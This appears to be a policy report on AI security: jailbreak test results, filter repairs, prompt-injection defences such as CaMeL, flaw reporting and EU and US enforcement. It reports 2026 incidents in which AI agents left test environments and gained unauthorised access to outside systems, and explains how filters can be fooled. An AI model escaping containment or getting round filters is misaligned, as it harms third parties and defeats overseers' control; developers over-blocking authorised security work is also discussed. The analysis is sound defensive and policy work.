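For each system, testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions with a single method. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and got at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

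| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Share of real requests refused | Computing cost, with the older system as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
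| Two-stage filter with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in the computing required is large and easy to verify. The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had the same true rate as the older one, testers would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. This comparison uses more data, but the questions, rewards and protected models changed between rounds.

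Testers also needed more time against the later systems. They found four methods that got the older system to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. They found one such method for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none for the final system in 1,736 hours.

Some of the attacks that beat the older system also made the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

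All the researchers worked at Anthropic, which sells the protected models, but they also report that expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The long search times in Anthropic's tests may therefore overstate the effort needed by an attacker with automated tools.

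### The repair of Claude Fable 5

One example of a filter repair on a product in use comes from the summer of 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled its model Fable 5 for all customers to comply with a US government order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the jailbreak to find a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. Before the model's release, testers had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

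By 1 July the model was back with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The repair was fast and strong, but the figure covers only one technique. Even against that technique, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 independent attempts.

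Montti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the repair's new filter may also block harmless requests. Anthropic had already acknowledged complaints that the model's safeguards were too broad.

In August Anthropic also adjusted its biology filters. IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026) reports that, by the company's own measurements, the system now falls back to a restricted response on 85% fewer biology questions. The system still restricts professional biology research and drug development. The developer keeps moving the line a filter draws between dangerous and harmless requests, and each move can let more attacks through or block more legitimate work.

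### Watching accounts

Account monitoring uses an attacker's failed attempts as evidence. A filter checks one conversation at a time, but a monitoring team can notice that the same customer has triggered the filter forty times in one morning and suspend the account.

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and the developer suspends an account after three attempts. An attacker with one account then has about a 3% chance of getting through before the suspension. Without suspensions, 300 attempts would give the same attacker a 95% chance. Monitoring can make a moderately good filter much more effective, but the benefit depends on how hard it is to open another account. The attacker needs about 34 accounts on average for one success, which is a serious obstacle if each requires a verified identity but a small one if accounts are free and anonymous.

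Innocent users trigger filters as well. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's latest system, someone who asks 100 questions a day would have one refused about every 20 days, or three in two months. A developer that suspended people based only on their number of refusals would eventually suspend innocent people who use the system often. Researchers in biology and chemistry would be affected most, because Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate filters did. The developer therefore has to consider how close together the refusals are and what the person asked, which requires keeping conversations and sometimes having staff read them.

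Tests such as Anthropic's do not measure the effect of account suspensions, because the company wants its invited testers to keep attacking. Real attackers may therefore find a monitored product harder to break than the testers did. Products that anyone can use without an account may be easier for real attackers to break than for testers.

### How much effort a jailbreak now takes

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides the longest independent record, covering two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems. The institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. This took 10 minutes in the first system, using a publicly known weakness, and over 7 hours in the second, using a new method, or about 40 times as much effort. A novice would probably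 need far longer.

The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including safety training, filters such as Anthropic's, and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers report. But it chose two systems to illustrate the improvement, and comparing other systems could show no improvement. Simple jailbreaks that anyone could find still worked on some recent models. Safeguards were also usually much weaker outside biology, partly because developers can block weapons questions without annoying many customers. A filter against hacking is harder to design, since security staff ask many of the same questions as criminals.

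By the end of 2025, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. However, the institute cautions that an answer can violate a company's rules without being correct or usable by a novice.

Newer tests also show wide differences between models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a July 2026 comparison in which FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak four models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt to get help from Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of succeeding for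 biological weapons and 5.7% for chemical weapons. The chemical figure was about four times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. A single failure does not amount to a universal jailbreak.

The institute found that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them and which products it chooses to protect. At least two companies have shown that much stronger safeguards are feasible, so weak ones partly reflect a company's priorities.

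### Why prompt injection may persist

The people who build and study these systems do not expect a complete fix. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In a December 2025 post on the security of its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and compared it to scams and social engineering. That same month, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre expressed the doubts about a complete fix described earlier.

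The people making these judgements know the systems well, but the companies also have a reason to lower expectations of their products. Measurements support part of what they say. Ma and colleagues found that filters work worst when users delegate most. If a user tells an agent to do whatever a document asks, a malicious request in the document may look just like a legitimate one, leaving the filter nothing to detect. On such tasks, their adaptive attack succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time against three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini. Against one of those filters, PIGuard, it succeeded 54.2% of the time on these open-ended tasks and 17.3% of the time on tasks the user had fully specified.

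Better training data would only partly help a filter, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request in one user's document and an attack in another's. To tell the two apart, the filter would need information about who wrote the sentence and what the user intended.

### What the filtering theorem proves

Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some filters must fail. They consider a filter that reads the user's prompt and decides whether to pass it to the model. Their first theorem states that there are language models for which someone can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. In symbols, for every such filter F,

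Pr[F blocks a harmful prompt] ≈ Pr[F blocks a harmless prompt]

where the difference is too small to matter in practice. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless prompts would then catch only about 1% of these harmful ones. To catch nearly all of them, it would have to block nearly everything.

The proof's two main assumptions are that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects and that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a known minimum amount of step-by-step calculation to solve. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions like the second, though nobody has proved them. Under both assumptions, a prompt can have a meaning that the model has time to work out but the filter does not. A second result covers a setting in which filtering the model's output is also computationally infeasible.

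The first assumption fits common practice, because companies want filters that cost much less than the model. The AI Security Institute has seen a version of this problem in practice, and warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it cannot follow everything it can.

But the theorem proves only that vulnerable models exist. It does not show that every commercial model is vulnerable, or how much work an attack on a particular product would take. It also does not rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, although such a filter could nearly double the cost of each answer. Finally, the theorem covers only filters without access to the model's internal calculations, so it does not directly apply to Anthropic's probe, which has that access but may still fail.

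Ball, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make a model safe with external filters alone and have to build judgement into the model. Their theorem does not apply to measures that don't depend on recognising harmful prompts, such as suspending accounts or restricting what an agent may do.

### Limiting what a fooled agent can do

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a design built on the assumption that outside text can fool the model. CaMeL divides the work between two models and uses ordinary code to control both.

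Suppose an employee of the online shop tells an assistant to find a supplier's latest email and send the invoice number in it to the shop's accountant. The first model receives only the employee's request. It writes a program to find the email, extract the invoice number, and send the number to the accountant. The second model extracts the number from the email, but it has no tools and cannot add steps to the program.

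An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It records where each piece of data came from and checks every action against rules written in advance. One rule might let the assistant send company data only to an address that the employee supplied or that is in the company's address book.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the second model may well be fooled, but it can only return a false invoice number, and no step in the program reads the customer list. CaMeL thus adds, outside the language model, the kind of separation that David C finds missing within it.

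CaMeL does not protect against everything. The false invoice number still reaches the accountant, who might act on it. If the employee asks for a summary of the email, the attacker can influence the summary. The rules can also be wrong. If the shop lets the assistant pay any account number that appears in an invoice, an attacker can get paid with a forged invoice that contains no hidden orders.

In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In the later tests by Ma and colleagues described earlier, CaMeL usually reduced task completion more than any other defence did.

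Some of the loss is hard to avoid. The first model has to write its program before anyone has read the data, so it cannot plan for a request like "do everything on my to-do list", where the instructions are in the data. A person can approve each extra step, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without checking. CaMeL also needs two models instead of one, and the company has to write and update the rules.

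Lighter restrictions can interfere less with an agent's ordinary tasks. Progent uses the user's request to decide which tools the agent may call, and updates this policy during the task. Against GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points. DRIFT lowered the attack's success rate to 6.4% but reduced task completion by 18 points. When the user's request is open-ended, both defences often let the agent read but not change anything, which protects the user but leaves some of the work undone.

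DRIFT also shows that the filter is likely to be the first part of such a defence to fail. It includes a kind of filter, a language model that judges whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task. Adapting the attack more than doubled its success rate against DRIFT on all three models for which Ma and colleagues give figures in their main comparison. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the rate rose from 3.9% to 9.0%.

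A correct rule in ordinary code does not become less effective in this way, because rewording an email does not change what the rule allows. Of all the repairs to an AI product, such rules are the most like a software patch. They last until someone changes them, finds a mistake in them, or gives the agent a new tool they do not cover.

### Updates that reopen old weaknesses

Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that used to work. A programmer who has fixed an SQL injection flaw can write a test that fails if anyone restores the faulty line. AI developers can keep a collection of old attacks for the same purpose, but these tests measure success rates, and small changes in those rates are hard to detect. If an update doubled the attack success rate from 0.5% to 1%, the developer would need about 4,700 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance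 of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

Retraining can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that training a model further on ordinary, harmless data could make it refuse fewer dangerous requests. A company that adapts a model to its customer service records might undo part of the developer's safety training without noticing. The models in that study are now old, so the size of the effect may differ today, but the finding is a good reason to test again after any retraining.

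An update can also leave a model's safeguards poorly matched to it. Anthropic's probe reads the internal calculations of one model. Retraining that model changes those calculations, so the probe then needs new testing and probably new training. A company that switches its product to a more capable model but keeps the old filter may create the mismatch that the AI Security Institute describes.

Developers sometimes deliberately weaken a safeguard to stop it from blocking harmless requests. Anthropic changed the biology filters in August to make them more accurate. A more accurate filter can let through more harmless questions without letting through more dangerous ones, but testers have to attack the new version to find out whether it does.

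If a repair makes a model worse and the operator restores the previous version, the weakness that the repair addressed also returns. With a filter or a permission rule, the operator can usually avoid this by reverting only the component that caused the trouble. Retraining changes the whole model at once, so the operator cannot revert only part of it.

### Models that anyone can download

Almost none of these fixes work on an open-weight model if the person running it does not want them. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer has no user accounts to monitor. In the AI Security Institute's tests, experts broke the safeguards of open-weight models much faster than those of well-defended closed models, though some poorly defended closed models were just as easy to break.

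Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how long a repair to a closed model can keep a dangerous ability out of reach. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Even if a company makes its model almost impossible to jailbreak for hacking, criminals may need to wait only about half a year for an open-weight model with similar skills.

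The delay is still useful because it gives defenders time to use the new ability first, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer". For example, a model that finds software flaws helps vendors repair some of them before criminals have an equally good tool. But vendors and their customers have to use that time, and many organisations were already falling behind, as the figures on unpatched software in 2025 showed.

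Developers of open-weight models have to build in protection before release. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so the model never learns what a jailbreak would extract. The institute reports early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method is. Someone who has the removed material could also train the model on it later.

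The outlook is better for prompt injection because the person running the model is usually the potential victim. A shop that runs its assistant on a downloaded model has a strong reason to install a more resistant version when the developer publishes one. It can also add a filter or restrict the assistant's access to customer data without waiting for the developer. But nobody else will make these changes for it. If the shop never hears of the new version, its assistant will keep its original weaknesses while attacks improve.

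## Who finds weaknesses after release, and who can force a repair?

People outside the developer find many of a model's weaknesses, but they often struggle to work out where to report a jailbreak, and many have no legal protection when they test a product. If a developer ignores a serious report, the European Commission has the strongest powers to force a repair, though only for the most capable models. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026 and has so far used them mainly to ask for information. Its first difficult cases concern models that left their test environments and entered other companies' systems, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model before its release.

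### Who notices first

A developer that hosts its model can search its records for suspicious use, including failed attacks that nobody else sees. Paid testers mostly find the kinds of weakness the developer pays them to look for. Independent researchers choose their own targets, as Aim Labs did when it found the EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft's assistant. Victims usually see only the consequences. If the online shop's assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, the customer may never learn that a prompt injection caused it.

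Sometimes the victim of an attack is the first to disclose it. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The public did not learn whose models were involved until 21 July, when OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

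### Why a jailbreak is hard to report

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, or could not tell which one to use. The forms ranged from 7 questions to 53, and only three channels accepted anonymous reports. Most asked for the model's name but not its version or how the person had accessed it, although developers need those details to repair the flaw. Only two asked whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

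Catalogues such as CVE suit flaws in a particular product, where the vendor can say which versions contain the flaw and which update removes it. A jailbreak is harder to catalogue because an attacker can keep rewording it and it may work on only some attempts.

It can also be unclear whether a jailbreak is a flaw. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. If one developer forbids its model to explain how to pick a lock and another allows it, the same answer is a flaw only in the first developer's product. Security teams may also redirect people who report jailbreaks. Google defines four categories of prompt attack in its vulnerability reporting programme but accepts only three, and it directs reports of forbidden content to other channels.

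Attacks often work on several developers' models, as the competition described earlier showed. When several products share a faulty software library, its maintainer can correct it once for all of them, but models vulnerable to the same jailbreak have no common file to correct, so each developer needs to hear about it and make its own repair. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a finder who contacts only one company may leave the others exposed.

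### One report for several developers

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), an earlier paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a way to share information about flaws that affect several developers. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the standard reports and the sharing system.

The reporting system is a website with an open-source form. Someone who finds a flaw first answers whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine the later questions, six of which are compulsory. The site then produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can process. The finder can download the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The system does not handle reports involving child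 sexual abuse material, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. For these cases, the site lists the authorities to contact.

The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which helped the designers correct confusing questions. But nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

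Wider sharing has risks too. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports. But each recipient keeps a copy, so a report sent to ten companies can leak from any of them. A leak matters more for a jailbreak than for a coding mistake. Details of a coding mistake become much less useful once customers have installed the patch, but a jailbreak that a filter now blocks may still help an attacker find a version that works.

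### Protection for researchers

Researchers who test a jailbreak often have to break the product's terms of use, which gives the developer grounds to close their accounts or sue. The EU Code of Practice addresses this for some researchers through Measure 3.5, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, which requires signatories to give enough independent external evaluators free access to a model after its release. This access includes the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that count as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model are exempt.

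Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. The promise has five conditions. The evaluators must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately access or use confidential user data unlawfully
- use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety
- threaten anyone with their findings
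- ignore the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities

That procedure must not let the company delay publication more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase a systemic risk. The Code does not specify who decides whether a longer delay is necessary.

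Some repairs take longer than six weeks. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft applied its fixes in May. Under a six-week limit, Aim Labs could have published by mid-March, well before those fixes. A short limit puts pressure on the developer, but it can also expose users before a repair is ready. Waiting longer might not help much with a jailbreak that nobody can fully repair, because some version of the attack may still work whenever the researcher publishes.

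The Code protects fewer people than the 2025 proposal would. Signatories choose the evaluators using criteria they publish, so their promise of protection does not appear to cover someone who finds a jailbreak and reports it uninvited. Developers that have not signed the Code have made no such promise.

In the United States, Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI in seven states, four of which had become law. It looked at how the bills treat people who use an AI model to look for flaws in other systems with the owner's permission, such as a tester the online shop hires to check its website. It found that none of the bills regulates these researchers or makes them liable, but none protects them either.

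Disclose.io, which campaigns on security research, worries that several of the bills could indirectly hinder authorised security testing. These bills require large developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which gives them another reason to block any request that resembles hacking, even if the user has permission. Hired testers might then be unable to use the best models to find flaws that criminals are looking for with other tools. The organisation presents this as an inference and admits that developers refused such requests before the bills existed.

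One objection is that the bills concern only disasters of roughly the scale set in California's law, and no authorised test comes close to causing one. Disclose.io replies that developers will restrict any ability that could in theory lead to such a disaster, which will also affect ordinary work.

A Michigan bill covers any attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" that is large enough to meet its threshold, whether or not the system's owner agreed to it. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond the permission granted, which excludes authorised tests. Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording, but notes that it does not prohibit a developer from treating an authorised test as misuse.

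### Objections to wide protection

The main difficulty is telling researchers from attackers, since both may send the same request and a criminal can claim to have permission. A law that required developers to serve authorised testers would therefore need a way to check authorisation, such as a signed agreement from the system's owner. This check would burden small research teams and reveal to the AI company who owns the systems they are testing.

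Jailbreak research raises a similar problem, because someone caught extracting dangerous information could claim to have been testing the safeguards. Conditions like the Code's partly solve this, because they depend on what people did with user data or their findings, which is easier to establish than their intentions. They do not help if publication itself causes the harm. As Rescorla argued about software, publishing a weakness that nobody else would have found can do more harm than good.

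A developer's promise not to sue a researcher also does not make criminal acts legal. The ban on possessing child abuse material, for example, still applies.

### What the European Commission can order

In the earlier example of a jailbreak found three months after release, the company investigated the report and improved its safeguards. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three steps the Commission could take if the company ignored the report instead.

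Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission could demand documents, including the company's Model Report and test results. If these were not enough, Article 92 would let it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, who could ask for access to the model and its source code. An alert from the Commission's scientific panel about systemic risks can also lead to an evaluation. Under Article 93, the Commission could require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

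The company might offer to improve its safeguards before that happens. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. This may be the most practical way to get a repair, because the company knows its model best and the Commission gains a specific promise it can enforce.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

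These powers apply to general-purpose models, and the duty to test and mitigate applies only to those with systemic risk. If the online shop's assistant leaked customers' addresses, the Commission could not use Article 55 to make the shop change its code. Recall is also a weak remedy for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Staffing may be another constraint. In June 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit. Experience with the EU's Digital Services Act suggests that enforcement will take time. Its duties for the largest online platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine in the first year.

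### The test incidents of 2026

The Commission's first major cases concern containment failures rather than jailbreaks. In several tests, models left the environments meant to contain them and reached outside systems. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports incidents at three developers, including one in May that involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software components.

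| Developer | Outside systems involved | What became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RubyGems | The incident happened in May. The Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted a required report. |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access during testing. |
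| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed their systems during a cybersecurity test. |

Whether such an incident must be reported depends on which rules apply. Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Act defines these as incidents that lead to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. An intrusion that exposes a company's files does not clearly fit any of these, though it might if the files contained personal data.

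The Code of Practice, which all three developers have signed, is clearer because it explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks. Signatories must send an initial report within five days, updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the cause, including any safeguards that failed. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, points out that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

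OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required this report but may not require developers to report similar incidents in future. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to give warnings within 24 hours could not have helped in July because it had not yet taken effect.

American state laws may not have required a report of the incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of reportable incident under the California, New York and Illinois laws require injury or much greater damage. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models might meet part of this description, but the public did not know enough about the incident to be sure. Arnold and Llerena object that a law should not require the authorities to already have the information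 a report is meant to provide.

### Does the AI Act cover a model before release?

The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" on systems and models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover real-world testing, but as MLex (2026) reports, it is unclear whether it applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems. One reading is that the test became a real-world test once the model reached another company's computers. Another is that the exemption still applies because the developer never chose to test the model there.

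Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. The Commission takes a broader view, saying developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

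The Code supports the Commission's position, since signatories agree to manage risks and report incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. If a court decided that the exemption covers these tests, signatories could still keep their promises, but the Commission would have difficulty fining those that didn't.

Even if the Commission is right about the duties, some of its powers would be of little use. Withdrawing a model from the market achieves nothing if nobody can buy it yet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company can respond by shutting down one model and using another. He suggests that regulators specify other measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.

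The dispute matters less for weaknesses in released products, because a company that ignores a jailbreak in its public chatbot cannot claim that the chatbot is still in research. The exemption also would not clearly protect a developer whose agent escaped from a test while running on a model already on sale. But a broad exemption could keep the AI Office from learning about a dangerous tendency until the developer submits its Model Report at release, when the office has less time to insist on stronger safeguards.

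### Where the investigations stand

American authorities have relied mainly on older laws. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face incident, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, and demanded that it stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could show that it could run them safely.

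A letter like this does not compel a company to act, and a subpoena compels it only to hand over evidence. Alabama issued a subpoena in August to find out whether OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California issued its own on 30 September. Delaware followed by early November, a year after it had approved OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

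An attorney general would normally need a settlement or a court order to force OpenAI to change how it contains its models. Consumer protection law may also be hard to apply, because it mainly concerns how companies treat their customers, and the July attack harmed another company. Alabama could avoid this problem if its investigators found that OpenAI had misled customers about the safety of its products.

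Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the European Commission was already in talks with the two companies on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August, to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models that had escaped their developers' control.

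*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily supplied documents about their incidents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

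## Do the duties reward real security, and how could they do so better?

Most of the duties reward work that ought to improve security, such as running tests and writing reports. But companies that have signed up to the same rules differ widely in how well their models resist attack. Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of an AI security duty. The duties could be tied more closely to results, though this would burden small firms and open-weight developers most.

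### Activity, output and outcome

A rule can measure a company's activity (whether it ran a test), its output (whether it fixed the weaknesses) or the outcome (whether attacks became harder or rarer).

Suppose the online shop hires testers to attack its assistant for four weeks, which is activity. They find ten ways to extract a customer's address and the shop blocks nine, which is output. If a skilled attacker then needs 30 hours instead of three to extract an address, that is an outcome. Good activity and output do not guarantee a good outcome, because the testers might spend the four weeks on easy attacks, or the nine repairs might block nine wordings of one trick.

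| Duty | What it mainly measures | How a company could comply without becoming harder to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing under Article 55 of the AI Act | Activity | Run tests that miss the important weaknesses |
| Frameworks under California's SB 53 and similar laws | Activity | Promise little and keep the promise |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | Activity | Show that tests took place, however poor they were |
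| Updates under the Cyber Resilience Act and US section 524B | Output | Patch the code while the model stays easy to fool |
| "Sufficiently robust" safeguards under the EU Code | Outcome, as the company defines it | Define acceptable risk generously |
| Cybersecurity under Article 15 of the AI Act | Outcome, with no set level | Choose a lenient threshold |

China's pass marks also measure an outcome, but mainly the content of a model's answers rather than its resistance to attack.

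Regulators have good reasons to measure activity, such as whether a company tests its systems. An inspector can confirm that a test took place, and a company controls whether it tests but not how hard criminals try. A badly protected product may also have no breaches because nobody has tried to attack it. The most practical outcome measure is therefore the effort an independent expert needs to break a system, as in the AI Security Institute's comparison of 10 minutes with 7 hours.

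A successful attack on a compliant product does not prove that a duty failed. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), compares the Act's approach to an industrial safety principle that a company should reduce a risk until reducing it further would cost grossly more than it is worth. Some risk remains even then. To judge the duty, we need to know how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

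### How much a completed test tells a regulator

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, five by AI companies and one at a hacking conference. The exercises had little in common. Two companies tested their models for six or seven months before release, while members of the public had 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to focus on the harm that was easiest to produce.

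All six red-teaming exercises found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The companies described mitigations instead, often so vaguely that outsiders could not tell whether they worked. Red teaming was still useful, because in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers objected that policymakers treated such a loosely defined exercise as an answer to every safety concern.

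*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) later measured one source of the inconsistency, which is variation in the instructions testers receive. Its review of 228 exercises and methods found that instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and that some never defined what would count as harmful. The researchers then had a language model rewrite five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which produced about 20,800 usable results against five models.

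Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. If a regulator required a rate below 20%, the same models would fail the test with examples and pass it without them. Some of the five original texts had examples and others didn't, so other differences between the texts may explain part of this gap. The evidence on level of detail is stronger because the researchers varied it deliberately. Against GLM-5.2, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only "physical harm" and 5.1% when they specified loss of life, a subject on which the model had stronger safeguards.

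A company that writes its own instructions can therefore improve its score without changing its model, perhaps unintentionally. Feffer and colleagues want companies to disclose the instructions, or at least describe them if publishing the full text would help attackers.

### Do developers that comply resist attacks better?

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published policies with the EU Code. It found no public safety framework at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The other five had frameworks with gaps. For example, Anthropic's framework described its safeguards as general aims without measurable procedures, and xAI's safeguards did not correspond to its own risk threshold.

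That comparison concerns documents, whereas FAR.AI's July 2026 test, described earlier, measured resistance to attack. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the attacks, but xAI's and Google's were easy to jailbreak. All four developers had signed the Code's security chapter, so signing did not guarantee strong safeguards. However, four models are too few to establish a correlation, and the test came days before the European Commission could impose fines.

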